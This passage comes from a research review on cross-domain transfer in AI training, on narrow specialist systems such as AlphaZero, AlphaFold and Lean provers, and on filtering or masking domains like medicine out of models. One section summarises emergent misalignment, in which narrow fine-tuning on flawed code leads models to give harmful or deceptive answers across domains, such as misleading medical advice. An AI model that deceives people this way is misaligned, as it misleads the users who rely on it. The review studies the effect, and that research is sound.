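Law and medicine also do not fit the simplest version of the explanation. Books and websites cover both extensively, yet training on mathematics did not help with either. One possible reason is that working step by step helps a model use the facts it knows without supplying those it lacks. Another is that Hu and colleagues trained a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, so there may have been less reasoning ability left to elicit. They also tried a different model, trained on mathematics, which gained 6.5 points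 in mathematics and 1.4 in the other domains. Coverage in pretraining may therefore be necessary for large transfer, but it does not seem sufficient.

### Larger models and open-ended tasks

Training does not reliably transfer more broadly in somewhat larger models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. So the distance between two domains again depends on the learner.

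They explain such differences with a simplified model in which reinforcement learning changes which strategies a language model prefers. If the model carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its chance of solving a new problem after training is

P(favoured and valid) / P(favoured)

Both probabilities describe the model before training. "Favoured" strategies are those that training rewarded most on similar problems, and "valid" ones solve the new problem. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training favours B and C. The model then stops using A, and uses B 60% of the time and C 40%. Its chance of solving the new problem rises from 20% to 40% if the problem requires C, but falls from 50% to zero if it requires A. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm another, and its effect can differ between models that start with different mixes of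 strategies.

Two studies of 35-billion-parameter models found more consistent benefits. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model trained to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands improved by 14.2 points on that task. It also improved by 11.5 points at predicting what happens in software engineering tasks, 11.8 in web searches and 5.0 in calls to other tools. These gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may have learned much of what it needed in earlier training. *ROSS* (2026) reports that additional training on mathematics improved every measured score in code and instruction-following. Training on code had mixed effects on mathematics, lowering one competition score by 1.8 points and raising two others by 1.6 and 2.7.

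A program can check or score answers to all of these tasks against a known result. Conversation has no such result, so Yin and colleagues used a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences, to score replies to 5,000 conversational requests.

| Training | MATH500 | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
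| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and coding about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics helped much less with conversation. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same asymmetry. The reward model may have given higher scores to good reasoning, in which case training on conversation also taught some of what mathematics training teaches. The order of training mattered again, as training on mathematics after conversation lowered the conversation score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

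Training on one social task seems to help most with others that have a similar structure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model trained in six social settings. Training on one kind of price negotiation raised the model's score on another from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on the second raised its score on the first from 0.32 to 0.50. Training on arranging calendars made the model considerably worse at one of these negotiations and at job interviews.

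### Learning mathematics from other subjects' questions

A model can also learn by distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote its own answers. Training then made each token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. Students trained only on code or science questions came close to their teachers' level in mathematics, and training on mathematics questions improved students' coding.

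This happened mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A teacher from a different base model mostly improved the student on the kind of question used in training, even if it was the stronger teacher. Li, Kong and colleagues measured how often the two models agreed on the 16 most likely next tokens. Agreement rose during training if the models shared a base model and otherwise stayed flat or fell. One explanation is that a teacher from the same base model differs from the student by a fairly small, general change in how it reasons, which the student can learn from almost any question.

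A teacher's weaknesses spread across subjects in the same way. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science, and training the student with it on either subject's questions lowered the student's science score. When each subject's questions went to a different specialist teacher, the student became more like whichever teacher handled more of the questions, even in subjects assigned to the other. The subject of the training questions is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn from them.

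### When narrow training changes conduct

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves almost everywhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on computer code with security flaws, after which the models gave harmful responses in unrelated domains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that most of this effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the implied intention mattered more than the code. According to Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens representations of badly behaved characters that the model acquired in pretraining. The *Persona Subspace* study found such a pattern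 before fine-tuning. Suppressing it during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This change of disposition affects how a model uses what it already knows, rather than adding to its knowledge. A model that becomes willing to deceive people can immediately give misleading medical advice, using medical knowledge it already had, but learning contract law does not teach a model which drugs are dangerous together. Emergent misalignment is therefore strong evidence that conduct can spread across domains, but it provides little evidence about whether knowledge does.

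## Can a strong AI be built for one domain alone?

Engineers have built strong systems for some single domains. The best-known examples play board games or predict the shapes of proteins and can do nothing else. It is less clear whether the same approach would work for programming or mathematics, where most of the strongest systems are general models or started out as general models.

### Games and proteins

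Older chess programs got much of their knowledge from people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that experts had chosen, such as king safety and pawn structure. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could find rules of thumb that worked well for Go, so Go programs had to learn, at first from records of games and later by playing against themselves.

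Silver and colleagues' program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules and a way to represent the board, but no advice on strategy. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search procedure used these estimates to choose moves. The program then trained the network on the results of the games. AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

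AlphaZero used the same network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games, but a separate copy was trained from scratch for each. The method was therefore general, but it produced systems that could each play only one game. Chess and Go are close in that moving from one to the other required almost no redesign. The experiment did not test whether a copy that had mastered chess would learn Go faster than one starting from scratch.

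Chess is an unusually closed domain. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and no fact about the outside world affects whether a move is good. A program can also generate as many practice games as it needs and score them without human help.

Predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids is less self-contained. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for this task from the AI company DeepMind. Teams in CASP, a regular contest, predict structures that other researchers are still working out by experiment. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest with a score of 244.0, and the second team scored 92.1.

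AlphaFold's designers gave it much more than a set of rules. They built on decades of experiments that had determined the structures of other proteins, as Rothman (2023) emphasises in *Starting at Go*. AlphaFold 2 also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains. The comparison reveals pairs of amino acids that tend to change together during evolution, a clue that the two are close together in the folded protein. One part of the network searches for these relationships, and another uses them to build a three-dimensional model.

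The domain was closed enough because these inputs contain most of the information the task requires, and experiments had supplied many solved examples. Researchers used physics, chemistry and a great deal of practical skill to run those experiments, but AlphaFold needed only the results. In Yudkowsky's terms, people had already used the background knowledge W and recorded their findings in a form that a narrow system could learn from.

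### A skill that is hard to learn by itself

In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark hope that narrow systems could be cheaper, easier to verify and less likely to have dangerous abilities than general ones. They investigated whether training a model on a single skill is always enough for it to learn that skill.

Their task concerns parity, which is whether a group of binary digits (bits) contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each problem has some control bits, which indicate the bits that count, followed by the task bits. In a small version with two control bits and four task bits, the first control bit might select task bits 1 and 3, and the second might select task bits 2 and 4. If the task bits are 1101, the possible problems are these:

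| Control bits | Type of problem | Task bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Atomic | 1 and 3, which are 1 and 0 | Odd |
| 01 | Atomic | 2 and 4, which are 1 and 1 | Even |
| 11 | Composite | All four, which are 1, 1, 0 and 1 | Odd |

Someone who can solve both atomic problems can solve the composite one by combining the answers; for example, an odd number plus an even number is odd. But the network has to learn from examples which task bits each control bit selects.

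The main experiment had 64 task bits and four atomic skills, each using four of the bits. The composite problem used all 16 of those bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on composite problems alone, and none learned to solve them within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the composite problem and the four atomic ones, and 27 of these learned the composite problem. Most of the 27 needed fewer than 200 million examples. Only about 40 million of those were composite, far fewer than the two billion that the first 40 networks failed to learn from.

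The composite problem is hard to learn by itself because even a network that has identified 15 of the 16 relevant bits does no better than guessing. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it reverses the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The atomic problems let a network find the relevant bits four at a time, and it then only has to combine four answers.

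Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks work out the atomic answers in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster and more often than networks with one, but 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also succeeded. So some of the benefit of the atomic problems must come from something other than this division of work between layers.

The result depends on the way the skills build on each other. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied an earlier version of the task, which has only atomic problems. In their simplified model, the fraction of a skill that a network has learned after training for time t is

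r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−c p t))

Here r₀ is the fraction at the start, p is the share of training examples that involve the skill, and c is a constant. Because p and t appear only as a product, a skill that makes up a fifth of the examples takes five times as long to learn as it would by itself. If all skills were independent in this way, training on the target skill alone would be the fastest way to build a narrow system. But the composite problem, which also made up a fifth of the examples in the mixed training, could not be learned in the time available when the other examples were left out.

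Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real domains. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra problems in their experiment were direct components of the skill, so the result supports training a narrow system on its domain's prerequisites, but not on unrelated subjects. AlphaZero may have avoided the difficulty because its opponent was always about as strong as itself, so it could learn to beat weak play before it faced strong play.

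### Cutting a general model down to one skill

If broad training is sometimes necessary, an engineer could train a general model and then prune it, removing the parts that a narrow task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using the prediction of Python code as the narrow task. With a method similar to attribution patching, they estimated how much the model's error on Python code would change if all of a neuron's parameters were set to zero. They then deleted the neurons with the smallest estimated effect.

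The model's error on Python rose quickly, but a little further training on Python brought it back down. For a given final size and amount of training text, this worked much better than training a small model from scratch. It also worked better than training a small model to imitate a larger Llama model. Michaud and colleagues consider these results tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model size. The comparison also excludes the cost of training the original general model, so it applies only to someone who already has one.

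Deleting neurons at random worked about as well. The randomly pruned models were worse at first, but the difference disappeared with further training. In one case, Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of this training, the model pruned by score was back to the original model's error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one had an error of 1.301.

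This is evidence against a compact set of Python neurons that an engineer could keep while discarding the rest. But it doesn't show that every neuron matters equally for Python, since the scores did help before the further training. Armstrong and colleagues disabled neurons without retraining and found some dedicated to code. The skill may be spread widely enough that any half of the network retains much of it, or the remaining neurons may quickly relearn what the deleted ones did. The scores may also have missed some important parts of the network. Their correlation with the true effects of deletion was 0.80 for neurons, on a logarithmic scale, but only 0.05 for the channels between layers.

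Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is also unclear how narrow those models were. They did check this in small parity networks that had learned two unrelated composite skills. After pruning a network as far as they could while preserving one skill, they could often still recover some of the other. The result varied greatly between networks with different random starting points, so even unrelated skills can become entangled by accident.

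### Specialists and general models in formal mathematics

Formal mathematics is a good field for comparing specialist and general AI systems. In a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof, so a program can train without a human judge, much as AlphaZero did. Several groups have built specialist provers for Lean, and general models can write Lean too.

Specialisation helps a great deal when the models are the same size. In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) compared two general Qwen3 models with the Goedel-Prover-V2 models, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning those Qwen3 models on Lean proofs. Each model had up to 32 attempts at each of the 488 competition-level problems in the miniF2F benchmark.

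| Size | General model | Specialist made from it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 6.8% | 42.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 12.7% | 48.6% |

The smaller specialist easily beat the larger general model. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger general model from Anthropic, solved 74.8%.

This does not settle which approach is stronger. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) cites a score of 88.1% that Goedel-Prover-V2's developers reported on the test portion of miniF2F, also with 32 attempts. Nabi and colleagues gave every model the same generic prompt and, after each failure, asked it to correct its previous proof instead of starting afresh, so the specialist may just be bad at making corrections.

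*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this weakness on 30 easier problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With 128 separate attempts at each problem, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 10.0% and Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0%. When the models instead had one attempt followed by up to 20 corrections based on Lean's error messages, Gemini's score rose to 36.6%, while the specialist's fell to 6.6%.

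Their system, LEAP, uses Gemini without any special training in Lean. If it can't prove a theorem directly, it proposes simpler statements from which the theorem would follow, and Lean checks that it does follow. LEAP then tries to prove the simpler statements, storing each one for reuse. The table compares LEAP with other systems on these problems, on a harder set of 30, and on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition.

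| System | Putnam 2025 | Easier olympiad problems | Harder olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0 of 12 | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | 0 of 12 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Hilbert (combines the two models) | 4 of 12 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Aristotle (includes specialised provers) | 9 of 12 | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| LEAP (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 12 of 12 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP's advantage over Hilbert and Aristotle may come from how it organises the work as much as from the model. When Kung and colleagues stopped it from sharing results between parts of a proof, its score on the harder problems fell to 40.0%. But the table shows that a system can reach a high level in formal mathematics without a specialist model. *Ax-Prover* (2025) had already reported that general models with access to Lean's tools outperformed specialist provers on several sets of problems.

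Results without such elaborate systems are mixed. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 280 single steps from textbook solutions in mathematical analysis. With eight attempts per step, five general models proved 65.0% to 87.9% of the steps, and three specialists proved 35.7% to 39.6%. On the complete exercises, the best general model solved 21.4% and the best specialist 7.1%, but two general models did worse than that specialist. The specialists had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their small size may explain much of the gap. In *MathAdv* (2026), the specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 came first with 21.88%, ahead of general models such as GPT-5.4.

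Geometry still favours a specialised approach. LEAP solved only one of six easier geometry problems and one of eight harder ones, which Kung and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expressing such problems in Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind used two systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in its own symbolic language, and AlphaProof handled the rest in Lean. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, but human experts first had to translate the problems into the formal languages. A narrow system may depend on someone with broader knowledge to put problems into a form it can use.

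### How narrow are the specialists?

Many specialist models began as general ones. Goedel-Prover-V2 started from Qwen3, which already had broad training, so its gain of more than 35 points shows the value of adding specialised training to general training, not of replacing it. Kripner and Straka note that the stronger provers with publicly available weights all come from large pretrained language models. Even AlphaProof relied on a general model: according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean for its training.

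NanoProof is closer to a truly narrow prover. Kripner and Straka trained it from scratch, first on general mathematical text and then on Lean proofs, including ones it found itself. It solved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, compared with 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which builds on a large language model. But NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, so its score is weak evidence of how good a narrow prover could become. As in the parity experiment, training also started with broader material that the final skill builds on.

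Narrow training can also limit a system within its own field. *TaoBench* (2026) points out that developers train specialist provers largely on definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and questions how well the provers cope with other definitions. AlphaZero did not have this problem in chess, because the rules are fixed. Mathematics is less closed because mathematicians often introduce new definitions, even though a computer can check every proof.

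### Many skills or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues end with two possible explanations for why today's models are so general. A model may have learned many separate circuits, each for a particular kind of task, or its intelligence may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything.

If general ability is a collection of separate abilities, an engineer should be able to copy the circuits for one field into a much smaller model without losing any skill in that field. A narrow system's size would depend on how much its field requires, and knowledge of other fields would not make it stronger. If general ability comes from one algorithm used in every field, a narrow system would need most of that algorithm to match a general one. Cutting the model down would then either weaken it in its own field or leave a system that could still learn other fields easily.

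The parity experiment suggests a third possibility: distinct skills may depend on some of the same simpler skills. A narrow system would then need the simpler skills its field depends on, which might be few for chess and very many for programming. For example, someone who writes software to calculate taxes has to understand both taxes and Python.

AlphaZero and AlphaFold don't help much to decide between these views, because a closed domain may not need general intelligence even if such a thing exists. The results in formal mathematics are more relevant, because Gemini's advantage there seems to come partly from planning and learning from error messages, which are useful in many fields. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence is a collection of completely isolated skills, but it fits both a unified algorithm and a set of widely shared skills.

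The pruned Python models fit the idea of a collection of separate skills in one respect, since a much smaller network could predict Python as well as the original. However, most of the text in a program is routine, so a low average error could hide the loss of rarer, harder abilities. A better test would be to give the pruned model hard programming problems, then measure how much training it needed to relearn subjects such as history. If it kept its programming ability but had to learn history almost from scratch, that would be good evidence for separate skills.

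## Can one domain be kept out of a general model?

A developer may want a general model that lacks one particular domain, usually for safety reasons. For example, the developer may want the model to help with ordinary biology research but not with making a biological weapon.

Trying to leave a domain out also tests whether it is separable. If its ideas interact mainly with each other, a model should still do well in neighbouring subjects without them. The attempt can fail because the model gets worse at neighbouring subjects that depended on the missing ideas, or because it stays good at the missing domain by working those ideas out from what it still knows.

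Researchers call the material a model should not learn the forget set, and the material it should still perform well on the retain set. The forget set is usually a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, but even fairly small models can learn some medicine, and many exams test it. Medicine also overlaps with biology, as knowledge of biological weapons does.

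### Filtering documents and filtering words

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages in which a classifier had labelled the medical text. They compared a document filter, which drops every page the classifier labels as medical, with a token filter, which acts on individual tokens within each page. The most effective version of the token filter replaces every medical token with a placeholder that the model is not trained to predict.

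One page in Rathi and Radford's data describes an indoor farm that uses little water, and mentions in passing that its sterile conditions keep out salmonella. A token filter can hide the few words about disease and keep the rest, but a document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. When they varied how much text each filter removed, the token filter hurt the model's performance in biology less for the same drop in medicine.

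They measured each filter's effect by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. To match the largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute for the token filter and about 1/30 for the document filter. They call the token filter's result a "7,000× compute slowdown". Larger models in this study also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The largest model with the token filter was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 20 million parameters, and with the document filter it was about as good as one with 330 million.

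These ratios correspond to smaller differences in prediction error, because error falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the error by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise the error by about 50%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by about 17%. The larger ratio is also uncertain. The largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the study.

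The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which supports the main finding. When they answered medical questions in their own words, they used medical terms but were rarely correct, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The token filter slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

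Two earlier studies filtered text more closely related to dangerous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The resulting model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, and kept its useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed more than 8% of documents before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, and found no decline in unrelated abilities.

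O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. When they had the models judge each answer separately, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

### Why larger models lose more

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which may seem surprising because larger models usually learn more from each example and might make better use of whatever the filter misses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and kept virology and general knowledge.

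They suggest that small models improve at any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from text on other subjects. Larger models have already learned this, so more of their further improvement comes from facts and terms found only in the subject's own texts. If this is right, domains become more separate as a model's background knowledge grows. That fits Yudkowsky's second definition, in which a domain only has to be compact relative to the background knowledge W.

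Some domains are too similar to others for filtering to have much effect. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories. They chose four themes and left at least three of them out of each filtered model's training data. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training, so it had learned most of what it needed from other stories.

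### Reserving parameters for one domain

A developer can leave the text in the training data and try to store what the model learns from it in parameters that are easy to delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents one version of this, called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of each layer for the forget set, then treats each piece of text according to its label. With biology as the forget set, the rules are as follows.

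| Label of the text | Parameters the model uses to predict it | Parameters the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Not biology | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

After training, the reserved parameters are set to zero. The rule for text labelled "not biology" prepares the model for this by training it to work without those parameters.

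The rule for unlabelled text makes the method tolerant of labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also changes them more than it changes the others, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from that text. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Languages are an easy case, however, because models tend to develop dedicated neurons for them anyway.

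Biology is harder to keep out of a general model. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

| Method | Biology removed | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
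|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Least | Least |
| Strict filter | More | Most |
| Selective gradient masking | Most | Between the two filters |

The weak filter made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects even though it kept all of their articles, so those subjects seem to draw on biology. The strict filter reduced the model's knowledge of biology more than the weak one did, so the model must also learn some biology from articles on the neighbouring subjects. With either filter, the model's general knowledge of culture, geography and history improved slightly, because those subjects made up more of its training. Gradient masking made the model slightly worse at them, by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would.

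These models keep biology separate because of how they were trained, just as the EMO model learned in training to use different experts for different subjects. An ordinary network may not keep biology separate.

### How much biology goes with medicine?

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give the best figures on how much suppressing one subject damages a neighbouring one. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text, then used some of it to suppress medicine during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical documents.

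The table shows how much higher the error on exam questions was in models with about 1 billion parameters than in a model trained on unfiltered text. The error is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. The last column is the increase for biology divided by the increase for medicine.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
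| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Token filter | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Document filter, then removal after training | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Document filter and suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Either filter lowers performance in biology about a third as much as in medicine, and hardly affects other subjects. By this measure, medicine is much closer to biology than to the other subjects.

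Suppression harms a model's medical ability more than the filters do, with relatively little spillover into biology. The spillover also shrinks as models grow. The ratio in the last column was 0.26 for a model with 113 million parameters and 0.15 for one with 521 million. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models take longer to develop distinct representations of medicine and other subjects, so suppressing one also harms the others.

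Spillover depends on the technical details of training as well as the subjects. Training software keeps a running record of recent changes to the parameters, which influences the next change. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. In a small model, using a single record for both raised the error on biology papers by 25.6 instead of 0.57, although general text was hardly affected. Large damage to a neighbouring subject can therefore come from a poor method, so it is weak evidence that two subjects are inseparable.

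### Proteins from viruses

Protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of amino acid sequences much as other language models learn to predict text, give an example of a cleaner separation. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations, and the researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with laboratory results. The table shows how much this correlation improved between a model with 8 million parameters and one with 3 billion.

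| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

For models trained without viral proteins, greater size brought only about a third of its usual benefit on viral proteins, but nearly all of it on other proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance suffered mainly on those families.

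The effect of filtering varied widely between viral families. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's ability to fill in viral sequences. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences may be due to chance.

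The separation may be cleaner than in medicine partly because of how the data is organized. A protein database lists each protein as a separate entry and records which organism it comes from, so researchers can remove the viral ones. Medical knowledge, by contrast, is scattered through pages about farming, history and sport.

### Where the filter draws the line

In the experiments with text, a classifier usually decides which text belongs to a domain. If it misses some medical text, the model will learn medicine from that text. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with about 11% of their reference labels, and when they added more errors at random, even small increases made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more text, but it makes the model worse at everything else.

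Gradient masking and similar methods cope better than filtering when some of the data is unlabelled. Roland and colleagues give each domain a small removable module, which stores most of what the model learns from that domain's text. When they labelled only half of the training data, a model with the modules switched off predicted text from the removed domains as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training.

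The classifier can also remove biology text by mistake, which makes the model worse at biology even if biology doesn't depend on medicine. The experiments do not distinguish between these causes, so the damage to biology is only a rough guide to how closely the subjects are linked. Even a perfect classifier would find text about medicine, which is not always the text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential passages may never mention the subject.

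Roland and colleagues warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Medicine and biology overlap, but a model can know a good deal of biology without being able to diagnose a patient. The abilities to defend and to attack a computer system may be much harder to separate.

### Does the knowledge stay out?

Knowledge that developers try to remove after training tends to return quickly with further training, which suggests that removal methods mostly hide it. Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. In the Wikipedia experiment, biology knowledge took about seven times as much further training to return after gradient masking as after a leading removal method. Suppression during pretraining lasted even longer in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, where medical knowledge took 20 times as much further training to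 return as with the document filter alone.

These multiples can make the protection sound stronger than it is. Even with suppression, the amount of text needed was only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the lost abilities of their largest protein model would cost less than $80 of computing time. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted after further training on 300 million tokens, more than 100 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's model needed.

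The difference may come partly from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted medicine as restored once the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model can recover much of that predictive ability by learning the style and common vocabulary of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, which probably takes far more text to acquire.

A domain can also return quickly after a filter has kept it out, because it may be close to what the model already knew. A chemist would likewise learn pharmacology faster than a lawyer would.

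### Looking up or working out what is missing

A model that never learned a subject may still be able to read about it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. When given the summary containing the answer, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. But the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary at hand. Filtered models can therefore find a fact in a text about a missing domain, but the test didn't measure whether they could use a library to solve a hard problem in that domain.

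A harder test is whether a model can master something its training text never covered. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed it several short Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the decoding function.

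Models trained on modern web pages, which include code, did far better at programming. Yet the 1930 model was about as good at basic language and number tasks as a modern model with the same design. It therefore had general competence without programming knowledge, but that competence was not enough for it to learn programming from a few examples. The older models' programming improved slowly with size, so a much larger one might do better.

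This experiment also illustrates how hard it is to keep knowledge out. Despite a filter meant to remove text from later years, the model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. It had probably learned this from misdated documents or from modern introductions to old books. Such leaks would matter more if good models needed very little text on a subject. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) argues that general ability can make up for some missing text. Its experiments included a 7-billion-parameter model that saw only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust.

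Individual facts may be even harder to keep out, because related facts can imply them. If a model loses the fact that someone lives in France, but retains the facts that she lives in Lyon and that Lyon is in France, it can still infer the country. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) looks for short chains like this that remain in a model after a target fact is removed. Filtering out a whole domain should break more of these chains than removing a single fact, but it will miss any that run through neighbouring subjects.

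*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test of whether a model can rediscover what it has lost. Researchers would remove a result, such as a theorem, along with everything that leads directly to it. They would then ask the model to derive the result again using only basic axioms and tools, and check the proof with a program such as Lean. Success would show that the model can rebuild part of a domain from knowledge outside it, provided that no trace of the original proof had survived. This would be much harder in a field like medicine, where many facts come from observing patients and cannot be derived from axioms.

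## What do separable domains imply for how AI advances and how it might be limited?

Three well-known arguments about the future of AI depend on how its abilities relate to each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an AI that is very strong in one difficult field to be close to strong in many others. The economist Robin Hanson expects many small advances, with no single system far ahead of the rest. Eric Drexler, who has written about future technology, expects AI systems to divide work into narrow tasks. They make claims about different things, so their views are less directly opposed than they seem.

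### Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees

LessWrong's *General intelligence*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, sets out Yudkowsky's argument in full. It amounts to this:

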